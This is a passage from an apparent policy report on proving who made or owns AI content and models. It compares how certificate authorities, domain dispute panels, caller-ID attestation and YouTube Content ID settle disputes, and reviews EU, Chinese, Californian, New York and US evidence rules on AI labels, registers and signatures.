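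The change addresses a weakness that land fraud has long exploited. In *Frazer v Walker*, a solicitor's clerk witnessed a signature that Flora Frazer had forged. A face check before signing would have been harder for her to defeat, but it wouldn't have shown the lender whether Alan Frazer had a tenant or whether someone else had a better claim to the farm.

A signature has replaced the witness, but the registry still has to process the signed application, and the registrar has kept the power to decide. The registry also uses AI to extract information from old documents and to help its staff find guidance. It expects AI to play a growing part in decisions, alongside "expert human judgement".

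### Reversing The DAO theft

A large enough group of users can rewrite a blockchain's history if they agree, though supporters of the technology often say that nobody can. Users did this to reverse the 2016 theft from The DAO, an investment fund on Ethereum. The fund had raised up to \$250 million from thousands of investors, on the principle that its program's result was final.

Ethereum's developers used a hard fork, which is a change to the software that makes it accept entries the old version would reject. They couldn't force anyone to install it, but enough users did for the reversal to take effect on the main ledger, and those who disagreed stayed on Ethereum Classic. The two ledgers have the same entries up to the fork but record different owners for the stolen money after it.

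The split worked surprisingly well as a compromise for a currency. Someone who held ten coins before the fork held ten on each ledger afterwards, and the two currencies together were soon worth more than the original had been. Arruñada takes this as a sign that people valued having a choice of rules, and that the threat of a split helps restrain developers.

A house can't split in the same way. Suppose Ben bought Olive's house through Finn's fraud, a blockchain recorded the sale, and half the users then installed software that reversed it. Olive would own the house on one ledger and Ben on the other, but only one of them could have the right to live there. Vermont's Secretary of State noted in 2019 that after such a split, anyone checking a record would have to know which version was authoritative. The software can't be used to determine this, because each version accepts its own history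 as valid.

Some later blockchains had formal procedures for making these decisions. EOS, which relied on a small group of elected operators, had procedures for arbitrating disputes, fixing faulty programs and freezing the accounts of people who misbehaved. It also let users name someone in advance to help them recover a lost key.

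## Who settles disputes over web certificates, domain names, caller identity and copyright matches?

Each of these systems already has somebody who settles disputes. Browser makers decide which certificate authorities to trust, panels of lawyers decide who keeps a domain name, and an industry body decides which phone companies may sign calls. YouTube passes copyright disputes between the parties until one of them gives up or sues. Most of these processes are faster than a lawsuit, but they rarely compensate victims of a mistake. Only the domain panels regularly rule on which of two claimants has the better right.

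### Web certificates

A certificate authority issues certificates that tie a public key to a domain name, such as northfield.example. Before issuing one, it checks that the applicant controls the domain, often by asking the applicant to put a particular code on the website.

C2PA has one official trust list for media files, but Google, Apple, Mozilla and Microsoft each keep their own list of trusted certificate authorities for the web. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, verifies an authority's documents and holds a public discussion before admitting it. In March 2026, Mozilla (2026) counted 30 requests in its system. Twenty-five were still at the stage of supplying or verifying information, and Mozilla had recently approved one.

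A dishonest or careless authority can issue a certificate for somebody else's website. In July 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and issued hundreds of false certificates, including one that worked for any Google site. Someone used it to intercept the connections of about 300,000 people, nearly all of them in Iran. DigiNotar noticed the break-in but didn't tell the browser makers, who found out in late August after a Gmail user in Iran reported a warning from Chrome. Chrome had a built-in list of the keys that Google's own sites used, a protection most other websites lacked. Browser makers removed DigiNotar from their lists of trusted authorities within days, and it was bankrupt by the end of September.

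Google's engineers then designed a system of public logs called Certificate Transparency, which uses the same kind of Merkle tree as Sigstore's log. It works like this:

1. Before issuing a certificate for northfield.example, the authority sends a near-final copy to several logs.
2. Each log's operator returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to publish the entry.
3. The authority puts the timestamps in the certificate.
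4. Chrome rejects the certificate if it lacks enough timestamps.
5. Northfield, or a company it pays, watches the logs for certificates in Northfield's name.

If Northfield finds a certificate it never requested, it can ask the authority to revoke it. Browser makers can also see the entry and judge how the authority responds.

### How an authority loses its place

The logs also let outsiders search for smaller faults. In 2024 they found that Entrust, a large American authority, had issued about 26,000 certificates with a missing detail. Entrust thought the defect was harmless and was reluctant to revoke the certificates because customers would have had to replace them quickly. That June, after several years of other incidents, Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new Entrust certificates from November. Mozilla then made a similar decision. Certificates already issued kept working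 until they expired, so Entrust's customers had time to find another supplier.

Google judges certificate authorities by a broad standard. Its policy, quoted in Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*, requires an authority's value to Chrome's users to exceed the risk of continuing to trust it. Google applied this policy in 2025 when it withdrew default trust from new certificates issued by Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary. *Déjà Vu in the WebPKI*, a post on the security blog Unmitigated Risk, described the decision as part of a familiar pattern in which authorities fail to learn from earlier removals.

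The next removal was more urgent because outsiders could have issued false certificates. On 17 October 2026 a researcher reported that eMudhra, an Indian certificate authority, had generated eight pairs of signing keys with almost no randomness, which made the secret keys easy to work out. Google blocked the keys without users having to update or restart Chrome, according to its *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026).

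Google also removed one of eMudhra's two top-level certificates from its trust list and asked how the company managed its other keys. eMudhra announced that it would leave the business, and its answers didn't satisfy Google. Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* set a cut-off date for the remaining certificate. The cut-off applies to the earliest log timestamp in a website's certificate, so eMudhra couldn't evade it by backdating a certificate.

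Website owners do most of the repair work after a certificate authority's mistake. eMudhra first estimated that about 30,000 certificates needed replacing, according to EconoTimes' *Google to Remove emSign ECC Root CA* (2026). When HARICA, a Greek authority, issued certificates that broke its own policy in 2026, industry rules gave it five days to revoke them. The Czech academic network CESNET, in *Information on HARICA Incidents*, told administrators to renew their certificates, including some they had already renewed after an earlier HARICA mistake.

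Browser makers can also force websites to replace their certificates when nobody has done anything wrong. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announced on 3 December that Chrome would stop trusting one type of certificate authority key, ECDSA P-256, on 15 March 2027. Affected websites have about 100 days to get new certificates before Chrome starts showing their visitors a full-page warning.

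A certificate authority that loses its trusted status can argue its case in public and reapply later, but it has no independent body to appeal to except a court. Google also runs its own certificate authority, so it makes rules for its competitors.

### Domain names

A domain name registry records who holds each name. If Quay registers northfield-models.example, the registrar that sells Quay the name doesn't check whether the name resembles another company's trademark.

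Northfield can complain under the Uniform Domain Name Dispute Resolution Policy (UDRP), which applies to .com and many other endings. Quay accepted the policy in its contract with the registrar. To win, Northfield has to prove all of the following:

- The name is identical or confusingly similar to a trademark in which Northfield has rights.
- Quay has no rights or legitimate interests in the name.
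- Quay registered the name in bad faith and is using it in bad faith.

If Quay's site imitated Northfield's to collect customers' passwords, Northfield would probably win. If a family called Northfield had registered the name for its clothing business, the complaint would probably fail on the second point.

Northfield chooses an approved dispute service and pays its fee. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, runs the busiest one. Quay has 20 days to answer. A panel of one or three specialists then decides from the documents, usually without a hearing, and gives written reasons. It can transfer the name to Northfield, cancel it or reject the complaint, but it can't award money.

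Neither company can appeal within the system. If Northfield wins, the registrar waits ten business days before carrying out the decision. Quay can stop the transfer by suing within that time in a court the policy allows. Either company can also go to court before or during the panel's work. How closely a judge re-examines the dispute depends on national law.

WIPO handled a record 6,282 cases in 2025, according to Domain Name Wire's *WIPO handles record number of domain disputes in 2025* (2026). Panels denied 5%, and the parties settled 15% before a decision. The other 80% ended in a transfer or cancellation, so complainants won about 94% of the cases that reached a decision. WIPO's published shares for 2024 are almost the same. The other approved services together issue about 44% of all UDRP decisions, according to GigaLaw's *Domain Name Disputes Rise and Fall in 2025*.

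Trademark owners could have a high success rate even if panels didn't favour them. They have to pay to bring a case, so they tend to bring strong ones, and many registrants never reply. Some of the names are plainly used for fraud. In one 2025 case that WIPO describes, the registrant had used the name in a scheme that nearly diverted \$800,000 to a fraudulent bank account.

Still, the complainant chooses the dispute service, which gives the services a reason to please trademark owners. Arruñada has a similar worry that fraudsters will choose the least careful registrar. But a domain registrant can ask for a three-member panel and go to court if it loses.

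Trademark owners can also abuse the process. A panel can find that a complainant brought its case in bad faith, which specialists call reverse domain name hijacking. A 2025 panel made this finding in a dispute over magicmen.com (DomainGang, *MagicMen.com UDRP*). Isenberg (2025), in *Domain Dispute Digest*, counted such findings in only 1.3% of decisions in the second quarter of 2025. The finding embarrasses the complainant but carries no fine, and the registrant still has to pay its own lawyer.

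In another 2025 case, a registrant said it had registered its name for a blockchain token platform and that any challenge would infringe its rights in that technology. The panel considered this irrelevant to whether the registrant could keep the domain name.

### Caller identity

Fraudsters often fake the number that appears on the recipient's phone, which is known as spoofing. American phone companies try to prevent this with STIR/SHAKEN, a system of signed calls. *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a set of proposals from the US telecoms regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), explains how the system works.

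The caller's phone company signs a short message containing the number and a grade, called an attestation. The message travels with the call, and the recipient's phone company checks the signature. The grades are:

| Grade | What the signing company asserts |
|---|---|
| A | It knows the customer and has verified the customer's link to the number |
| B | It knows the customer but hasn't verified the link to the number |
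| C | It has no relationship with the caller, or can't meet the conditions for A or B |

A phone company needs a certificate to sign calls, and it needs a token to get a certificate. An industry body called the Governance Authority sets the rules for both. A company called iconectiv issues the tokens, and eleven approved certificate authorities issue the certificates. An applicant for a token must have a revenue form on file with the FCC, an industry company number and a listing in the FCC's database of plans against illegal automated calls. Nobody has to check whether the applicant is a legitimate business, and the FCC thinks this lets bad companies in.

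The Governance Authority can revoke a token if a company breaks its agreement, for example by giving an A grade to calls that don't qualify for it. The company can first appeal to the Authority's board. If the board upholds the revocation, the company has 60 days to ask the FCC for a review. Under the rule reproduced by FindLaw, FCC staff review the case from scratch and normally decide within 180 days. While a timely appeal is pending, the company doesn't break the signing rules by lacking a token.

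No company had used this right of review by May 2026. The Governance Authority told the FCC that it had never permanently revoked a token on its own initiative except over unpaid fees or missing revenue data. It had revoked others after the FCC took action. Some companies accused of improper grading had corrected the problem and kept or recovered their tokens. As far as the FCC knew, the Authority had never suspended or removed a certificate authority.

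If a fraudster spoofs a person's number, that person can report the company that signed the calls. But if the Governance Authority declines to act, the existing rule gives the person no right to an FCC review. The FCC asked in its proposals whether to add that right.

### Are signed calls more honest?

The caller-verification company Numeracle told the FCC that 48% of illegal calls had an A grade. The American Bankers Association examined 12,900 calls that illegally spoofed the numbers of 47 banks, retailers and healthcare providers, and found that more than half had an A or a B.

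These figures don't show that an A is worthless, because they leave out how often honest calls get one. Suppose that one call in 20 is illegal and that 80% of legal calls have an A grade. With Numeracle's 48%, the share of A-graded calls that are illegal is

$$P(\text{illegal} \mid A) = \frac{0.05 \times 0.48}{0.05 \times 0.48 + 0.95 \times 0.80} \approx 3.1\%.$$

An A grade would then lower the estimated chance that a call is illegal from 5% to about 3%. If only 48% of legal calls had an A, the grade would provide no information.

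Some illegal calls also correctly receive an A, because the grade doesn't show whether the caller is honest. A fraudster can rent a number and call from it, and the phone company can truthfully report that the customer has a right to use it.

Other calls clearly get the wrong grade. Lingo Telecom gave an A to 3,978 spoofed calls in which an AI-generated voice imitated President Biden. TNS, which sells call-screening services, found that in the first half of 2025 certain large carriers gave an A to about 8% of their calls from invalid numbers, while smaller carriers gave an A to 57% of theirs. In its 2026 report, TNS said that an A now provides less assurance that a call is legitimate.

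Many calls have no signature. TNS found that carriers signed 85% of traffic between the largest companies in 2025 but only 17.5% of traffic between smaller ones, according to BriefGlance's *Robocall Mitigation Gap Widens Between US Telecom Giants and Smaller Carriers*. The signatures work only on internet-based phone networks, and smaller companies have been slower to upgrade.

When the FCC required signing in 2020, it decided not to intervene in the industry's governance. In May 2026 it proposed to make the Governance Authority vet applicants, investigate suspicious companies and report its enforcement work every quarter. It also asked whether a certificate authority may serve related phone companies, since it might overlook their misconduct. The FCC has since adopted rules on which internet phone companies can get numbers directly, according to Telecompaper's *FCC adopts new robocall rules;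 allows prisons to jam mobile phones*. Those rules are separate from the signing proposals.

### Copyright matches

YouTube's Content ID looks for copyrighted music and film in the videos that people upload. Suppose a record label thinks that Amara has used its song in a video about the flood. YouTube describes these steps in its transparency report for late 2023:

1. The label gives YouTube a reference copy of the song and states what rights it owns.
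2. YouTube's software compares fingerprints of new uploads with fingerprints of the reference copies. It finds a match in Amara's video.
3. The software does what the label has chosen in advance, such as blocking the video or sending its advertising revenue to the label.
4. Amara disputes the claim. The label has 30 days to release or reinstate it, and if the label doesn't answer, the claim lapses.
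5. If the label reinstates the claim, Amara can appeal. The label then has seven days to release the claim or file a formal legal request to remove the video.
6. If YouTube removes the video, Amara can file a legal notice asking for its return. YouTube restores the video unless the label shows within ten business days that it has started legal action.

So Amara's opponent makes the first decision on her dispute. YouTube says it can't determine who owns a copyright because "we are not a court of law".

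YouTube corrects its own database. If a reference copy seems to be causing false matches, staff ask the rightsholder to review it. If the rightsholder doesn't answer, staff remove the copy, which releases every claim based on it. One bad entry can affect thousands of videos. A news channel once submitted a broadcast containing NASA's public-domain footage of a Mars rover, and Content ID made claims against other channels that had used the footage, including NASA's.

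In 2025 Content ID made about 2.5 billion claims on behalf of 4,454 active rightsholders, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*. Uploaders disputed 12.8 million of them, or 0.51%, and won 67% of those disputes. Of the uploaders who lost and appealed, 75% won. The rightsholder had to sue or let the video return in 10,698 cases, and fewer than 1% of those, or at most 106, led to a lawsuit.

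The low dispute rate doesn't show that the other 99.5% of claims were correct, because an uploader may not know the law, may not think a small video is worth the trouble, or may fear a formal removal request. An uploader's win doesn't prove the claim was wrong either, since the rightsholder may have missed the deadline. But uploaders defeated about 8.7 million claims in one year, so even a small error rate affects many people.

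Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert tested the system for *Out of Tune* by privately uploading several thousand videos. They considered the matching technology advanced but were more critical of the institutional arrangements around it. A perfect match can show that Amara's video contains the song in the reference copy, but not that the company that submitted the copy owns the song.

### 50,000 songs with a false owner

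Jose Teran and Webster Batista Fernandez exploited this weakness. From 2017 to 2021 they claimed to own more than 50,000 songs by other musicians and collected the royalties. Their company, MediaMuv, didn't have direct access to Content ID, so they worked through an intermediary that did. They sometimes supplied forged documents that purported to come from the artists, according to TorrentFreak's *U.S. Indicts Two Men for Running a $20 Million YouTube Content ID* (2021).

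The scheme brought in about \$23.4 million, according to the US Department of Justice, which announced a 70-month prison sentence for Teran. Batista also went to prison. After hundreds of artists came forward, the court ordered the two men to pay \$3.3 million in restitution (TorrentFreak, *YouTube Copyright ID Scammers Must Pay Artists \$3.3m Restitution*), about a seventh of what they took.

The musicians had less protection than Olive would have under title registration. Uploaders could dispute individual Content ID claims, but the musicians needed a criminal investigation to expose the scheme and a court to order repayment.

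### How well have private deciders worked?

A domain panel comes closest to judging a dispute like the one between Northfield and Quay over their model, because it hears both sides and decides who keeps the name. But its job is easier, because it can usually rely on a trademark office's record of the complainant's rights, and taking the name from one company gives it to the other. Browser makers and the Governance Authority mainly decide whom to trust, which doesn't establish who was right in a particular dispute.

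Supporters of private governance can cite the speed of Chrome's response to eMudhra. Google blocked the stolen or guessable keys within three days, whereas Paul Reviczky needed about 18 months to recover his house and clear its mortgage. Feisty Duck's web security newsletter *Web PKI Ditches TLS Client Authentication* calls the web's certificate system "by far the most well-managed" of its kind and credits Apple, Chrome and Mozilla. It also accepts that people may dislike some of their decisions.

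The domain dispute policy also has support from both sides. The Internet Commerce Association, whose members invest in domain names and may have to defend against complaints, worked with WIPO on a 2025 review that recommended modest changes and affirmed the policy's success. Content ID has paid rightsholders more than \$12 billion, and its 2.5 billion claims a year are far too many to send to court.

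Critics answer that people may stay because they have no alternative. Commenting on YouTube's 2021 figures, the digital rights group EFF wrote that dissatisfied creators can't leave because YouTube is "the only game in town". The legal scholar Henning Grosse Ruse-Kahn describes such platforms as "functional sovereigns". YouTube writes the rules for Content ID, and Amara can't take her audience to a competing system with better rules.

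Incentives may explain why browser makers have been stricter than the phone industry. Chrome's users could suffer if Google trusted a bad authority, and they can switch browsers. The Governance Authority depends on fees from the companies whose tokens it would have to revoke, while most of the harm falls on people who receive the calls and have no say in its decisions. This compares only two systems, but it suggests that private control works better when whoever decides has something to lose from being lenient.

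Even the stricter bodies that settle these disputes rarely compensate victims. Lingo agreed to a \$1 million civil penalty over the Biden calls, but that money goes to the government, not to the people who received the calls. None of the four systems has a general compensation fund like HM Land Registry's.

| Question | Web certificates | Domain names | US caller identity | Content ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
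| What does the record contain? | The key for a domain name | The holder of a name | The signing company and its grade for the call | Claimed rights in music and film |
| Who checks at entry? | Certificate authority | Registrar, but not for trademark conflicts | Caller's phone company | YouTube vets who gets access; rightsholders or intermediaries supply the ownership data |
| Who decides a dispute? | Browser maker, about authorities | Panel of one or three | Governance Authority, about phone companies | The claimant at first, and a court if neither side gives up |
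| What is the remedy? | Revocation or loss of trust | Transfer or cancellation | Loss of the token | Release of the claim or return of the video |
| Is there an appeal? | No independent one | A lawsuit | The Authority's board, then the FCC | A second review by the claimant, then legal action |
| Who pays for error? | Mostly website owners and users | The party that was wronged | Mostly people who receive the calls | Uploaders and artists, unless a court orders repayment |

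## What weight do current laws give to AI labels, signatures and registers?

Few current laws treat a label or a register entry as evidence of who made or owns anything. Most require companies to mark AI content or register AI systems so that officials can supervise them. The main exception is the European Union's eIDAS Regulation. It requires courts to presume that certain signed data is intact and came from the named organisation unless somebody shows otherwise. None of the laws in the table creates a body that could choose between Northfield and Quay.

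| Law | Start date | What it covers | Who checks | Effect in a dispute over origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, marking | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for older systems | Generated sound, pictures, video and text | National authorities or the EU's AI Office | None specified |
| EU AI Act, database | 2 August 2026 on paper; the database is due in the second half of 2027 | AI systems for high-risk uses | Companies enter their own data and authorities supervise them | None specified |
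| EU eIDAS Regulation | 2016; ledgers added in 2024 | Qualified services such as seals, timestamps and ledgers, all voluntary | Auditors and national supervisors | A presumption that the other side can rebut |
| China, labelling | 1 September 2025 | AI-generated content | Platforms and several regulators | None specified |
| China, filing | 2022 for algorithms, 2023 for generative AI | Services that could influence public opinion | Cyberspace Administration of China | None specified |
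| California AI Transparency Act | 2026 for AI providers, 2027 for platforms, 2028 for devices | Pictures, video and sound | State and local government lawyers | None specified |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Large AI developers | An office in the state's financial regulator | None specified |
| US Federal Rules of Evidence | 2017 for certified copies | Copies of electronic files | The judge | No witness needed to authenticate the copy |

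### Marks under the EU AI Act

Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers, the companies that market generative AI systems under their own names, to put a machine-readable mark on the systems' output so that software can detect that AI made or altered it. Providers don't have to mark the results of standard editing, such as using AI only to brighten a photo. Organisations that use the systems have a separate duty to disclose any deepfakes they publish.

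These duties began on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, gave providers until 2 December to mark the output of systems that were already on the market. The rule on disclosing deepfakes had no extension.

The Act doesn't prescribe a technique, but a voluntary code of practice that the European Commission published in June gives more detail. CEPIC's *European AI Office releases Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated content* reproduces an interpretation by the standards body IPTC, in which providers use both signed metadata and a hidden watermark, and may add fingerprinting or logging, "which requires a registry database". Such a database would store patterns for comparison so that a detector could recognise a provider's own output, which would make it a registry only in the engineers' sense. Recording a fuller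 history of the content is also optional, according to IPTC (2026).

CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories* reported that the code had 190 signatories by the end of July, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Commission promises in its guide *How to sign the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) that enforcement against signatories will focus on whether they follow the code. But the July amendment states that such codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity", so following the code doesn't automatically prove that a signatory has complied with the Act.

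National authorities enforce the marking rules, except that the Commission's AI Office supervises most systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider or corporate group. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

Suppose the shopkeeper framed as a looter complains that an AI company failed to mark the fake picture. An authority could investigate and fine the company, but the Act gives the authority no procedure for declaring the picture false. The AI Office's fines go into the EU budget, not to the shopkeeper. In a defamation case, a court would weigh the mark, or its absence, like any other evidence.

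The law could still change what people infer from a missing mark. Suppose that 30% of pictures come from AI, that half of those have a detectable mark, and that no real photograph has one. The probability that an unmarked picture came from AI is

$$P(\text{AI} \mid \text{no mark}) = \frac{0.30 \times 0.50}{0.30 \times 0.50 + 0.70} \approx 18\%.$$

If the law raises the marked share from half to 90%, the probability falls to about 4%. Viewers would then have good reason to trust unmarked pictures more. That trust would also help a forger who removes a mark, because the 4% is an average over all unmarked pictures and is a poor estimate for a picture that somebody had a motive to fake.

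### Labels in China and California

China's labelling measures require one label that the public can see or hear and another in the file's metadata. The metadata label records that the content is AI-generated, the provider's name or code, and a reference number for the content. A mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025, specifies the metadata fields. Providers may add a watermark or data that protects the label from tampering, but the measures don't require either. An unprotected label is easier to forge than a signed credential, and China addresses this mainly by prohibiting people from maliciously forging, altering or removing labels.

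Platforms have to check uploads, and what they tell viewers depends on what they find:

- If the metadata contains an AI label, the platform states that the content is AI-generated.
- If it doesn't, but the uploader declares that AI was used, the platform states that the content may be AI-generated.
- If there is neither a label nor a declaration, but the platform detects other signs of AI, it states that it suspects the content is AI-generated.

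This scale shows uncertainty more accurately than a single label would, but it also lets a platform cast doubt on a real photograph. If software finds suspicious traces in Amara's picture, viewers will see the platform's suspicion before anyone asks her for the original.

The platform adds its own name or code to the metadata, so officials can trace both the service that generated the content and the one that spread it. A user can ask a provider for a copy without the visible label, but the provider must keep records of the request for at least six months. These rules help officials find a company to hold responsible, but they don't establish whether the user who typed the prompt owns the result.

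California's AI Transparency Act covers AI providers with more than a million monthly users. They must put a hidden disclosure in generated pictures, video and sound, naming the provider and the system and giving the time of creation and a unique identifier. They must also offer the public a free detection tool for their own content. The law doesn't cover text. A 2025 amendment, AB 853, moved the starting date from January to August 2026 and added duties for other companies:

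- From 1 January 2027, large online platforms must look for provenance data that follows a widely adopted standard, let users inspect it, and not knowingly strip it out.
- From 1 January 2028, makers of new cameras, phones and recorders must let users include a hidden disclosure of the device and the time, and must switch this on by default.

These duties could make credentials much more common, since many are now lost when people upload a file. But a platform only has to show what the data contains. If a thief has replaced Amara's credential with another valid one, the platform can comply by displaying the thief's. The state's attorney general or a local government lawyer can seek a penalty of \$5,000 per violation from an AI provider, with each day counted as a separate violation, but nobody is responsible for deciding which credential is right.

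### Do the laws expect too much?

The Microsoft researchers who studied credentials and watermarks in January also warned that some requirements in the marking laws are technically impossible to meet, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft's research argues AI media authentication doesn't work reliably*. California asks for hidden disclosures that are "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", yet skilled attackers can remove even good invisible watermarks. The researchers fear that companies will rush out weak tools and that the public will lose trust in all of them. They want lawmakers to raise their demands gradually as the technology improves.

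Lawmakers addressed part of this criticism in the laws. California's requirement applies only as far as is technically feasible. Article 50 has a similar limit and also takes account of cost and the state of the art. Signatories to the EU code commit to doing their best to make their marks hard to remove (Munch, 2026, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*). Microsoft has to obey these rules, so it has an interest in loosening them, though it did sign the code.

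The feasibility limit is a good answer to the complaint that companies could be penalized for failing to do the impossible. It doesn't address the worry about public trust, because someone looking at a label can't tell how robust the technique behind it was. Someone also has to decide what counts as feasible. In the EU, the Commission assesses whether the code is adequate and can impose common rules if it isn't. In California, the question would probably reach a judge only after a government lawyer sued.

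### Registers that serve supervision

The EU's planned database will list AI systems for high-risk uses such as hiring, education and policing. Providers enter the information themselves and most of it is public, according to the current text of the AI Act reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 71*. Entries about policing, migration and border control go into a section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can see.

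The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains how registration works in the trial version of the database. A provider first proves its identity. For each system, it then uploads instructions for use and a declaration of conformity, in which the provider itself states that the system meets the EU's requirements. Certain biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, also need a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that governments have authorised to assess products. This check is independent, but it concerns safety and compliance.

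A register entry can't establish who made a model, partly because the Act's definition of a provider includes a company that has somebody else develop a system and then markets it under its own name. Northfield and Quay could each build a recruitment service on the same model and truthfully register as the provider of that service.

Providers must also register systems that fall into a high-risk category but that they consider exempt because the systems pose no significant risk. The July amendment simplified these entries by removing the provider's short summary of its reasons for claiming the exemption. Providers must still document their assessment, and authorities can ask for it, but the public will see only which exemption the provider relied on.

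It is unclear when the duty to register high-risk AI systems begins. The amendment postponed the main requirements for these systems to December 2027 for uses like hiring and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It did not move the separate article on registration, which Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including business registration requirement for Annex III high-risk AI systems* lists as formally applicable from 2 August 2026. But the postponed provisions include the rules that define which systems are high-risk. *EU's high-risk AI database pushed back to mid-to-late 2027* (Henning, 2026) reports that the Commission won't open the database until the second half of 2027. In December 2026, companies therefore seem to have a duty to register high-risk systems even though the database has not opened and the rules defining those systems do not yet apply.

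China already runs registers of algorithms and generative AI services. A company whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must file details of its algorithm within ten working days of launch, including its type and the company's own assessment of it. Generative AI services for the public also need a security assessment and a separate filing, often called model filing. The Cyberspace Administration publishes lists of both kinds of filing. Services built on another company's filed model must display that model's name and filing number, which gives users some information about the technology's origin.

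That information depends on the service admitting what it uses. If Quay filed Northfield's model as its own, Northfield could object, because the administration's notices about algorithm filings ask anyone with doubts to send evidence. The EU's database rules offer less than this. Officials might also refuse or cancel a filing that contained false statements. But the filing rules don't provide a hearing where the two companies could argue over the model, and removing Quay's entry would not transfer any rights to Northfield.

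New York's RAISE Act (the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) will register companies rather than individual models. It applies to companies that develop the most powerful models and have more than \$500 million in annual revenue. They must also publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The state will know from a registration whom to contact and hold responsible, but most companies with a rival claim to a model will be too small to be on the register.

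Supervisory records can still be useful evidence. If Quay told a regulator in March that it had licensed its model from Northfield, it would have trouble claiming in court in June that it had trained the model itself, because the register entry would count as Quay's own earlier statement.

The US copyright register has a more direct legal effect. If an owner registers a work within five years of publishing it, a court treats the certificate as initial evidence that the copyright is valid and that the facts stated in it are true. Examiners review each application, but they don't decide between rival claims and may register both. Whether copyright protects model weights is unsettled, because US law requires a human author and a training program sets the weights automatically.

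### Presumptions under eIDAS

A party who makes a claim in court usually has to prove it and loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. Under a presumption, once the party proves one fact, the court accepts a second without further evidence unless the opponent disproves it.

The eIDAS Regulation attaches presumptions to several services when they are "qualified", meaning that they meet the regulation's strictest requirements. Registered delivery and archiving are among them, but these three matter most for provenance:

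| Service | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| Qualified electronic seal (an organisation's digital signature) | The data is intact and its stated origin is correct |
| Qualified timestamp | The date and time are accurate and the data is intact |
| Qualified ledger | The entries are intact and in the correct order |

Suppose Northfield puts a qualified seal on its model's list of hashes, and a customer later claims that Northfield supplied a different, faulty file. The case might go like this:

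1. Northfield shows that the seal is valid, that its certificate came from a qualified provider and that a certified device created it.
2. The court presumes that the list came from Northfield and that nobody has changed it.
3. The customer can try to rebut this, for example with evidence that an intruder was using Northfield's sealing key that week.
4. If the rebuttal succeeds, Northfield has to prove where the list came from by other means, such as its server records.

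National law determines how much evidence a rebuttal needs. Under Germany's code of civil procedure, someone disputing a person's qualified signature must present facts that raise serious doubts about whether that person made the statement, so a general claim about the risk of hacking would not be enough.

The presumption of origin covers who issued the data, not who created what the data describes. Northfield and Quay could both put qualified seals on identical model files, and a court could accept both presumptions without contradiction, because each company issued its own sealed copy. If Quay had stolen the model and sealed it first, a qualified timestamp would only confirm Quay's earlier date.

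Most of the signatures that AI companies use don't qualify for these presumptions. A C2PA certificate from an ordinary authority isn't a qualified certificate, and neither is the short-lived certificate that Sigstore issues for signing a model. A European court can't reject such a signature merely because it is electronic or not qualified, but the party relying on it may have to explain and prove how the system works. The Qualified Electronic Signatures that HM Land Registry accepts are defined in the British version of the same law.

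Supervision and liability rules support these presumptions. Accredited auditors inspect each qualified provider at least every two years, and national authorities grant and withdraw qualified status. The regulation makes providers liable for losses they cause intentionally or negligently by breaking its rules. Anyone suing an unqualified provider must prove fault, but a qualified provider is presumed to be at fault unless it proves otherwise. If a provider carelessly issued a certificate in Northfield's name to an impostor, a bank that relied on it might recover its loss. The bank would have no such claim against the provider if the provider had correctly identified Quay and Quay had then lied about training the model.

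### Hashes and suspected fakes in court

American federal courts have a narrower rule for hashes, Rule 902(14) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, in force since December 2017. It lets a qualified person certify that a copy of an electronic file is authentic, usually by comparing its hash with the original's. If Amara's photo becomes evidence in an insurance case, a technician can copy it from her camera and sign a certificate instead of testifying. The other side gets notice and a chance to challenge the certificate.

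The certificate shows that the court has the same file that was on the camera, but not that the flood happened. On that point, Amara has to meet the general standard in Rule 901, which requires enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the photo is what she says it is. Her own testimony would often be enough, though the jury can still decide that the photo is fake.

Some lawyers think this standard is too easy to meet now that anyone can generate a convincing picture. The committee that drafts the federal evidence rules considered a new Rule 901(c), under which the party objecting to a picture would first need evidence that could support a finding that AI had fabricated it. The party offering the picture would then have to persuade the judge that it was more likely than not authentic. In 2025 the committee kept the draft in reserve rather than publishing it for comment, partly because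 judges had seen few such disputes and seemed able to manage them under the existing rules.

The committee did publish another proposal, Rule 707, and took comments until 16 February 2026. It would apply when someone offers a machine's output as evidence without an expert to explain it, and a human witness giving the same opinion would have to qualify as an expert. The judge would have to find that the output rested on sufficient data and a reliable method. Because of the steps that follow public comment, the rule could not take effect before December 2027.

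Rule 707 could matter for watermarks. If the shopkeeper offered a printout from Google's detector as proof that the looting picture came from AI, the judge might ask how often the detector is wrong. Google keeps the decoder private, so the shopkeeper might not be able to answer without Google's help.

The 2021 online litigation rules of China's Supreme People's Court distinguish between whether a record is intact and whether it is true. If data on a blockchain passes a technical check, a court may find that nobody has altered it since it was uploaded, unless there is sufficient evidence to the contrary. If a party argues that the data was already false before it was uploaded, and gives evidence or reasons, the court must look into the claim and can consider how the data was created and whether other evidence supports the data. Northfield could therefore accept that Quay's training records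 had stayed intact on a blockchain for a year and still try to prove that Quay had invented them the day before uploading them.

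## What would a registry for AI provenance have to do, and what speaks against it?

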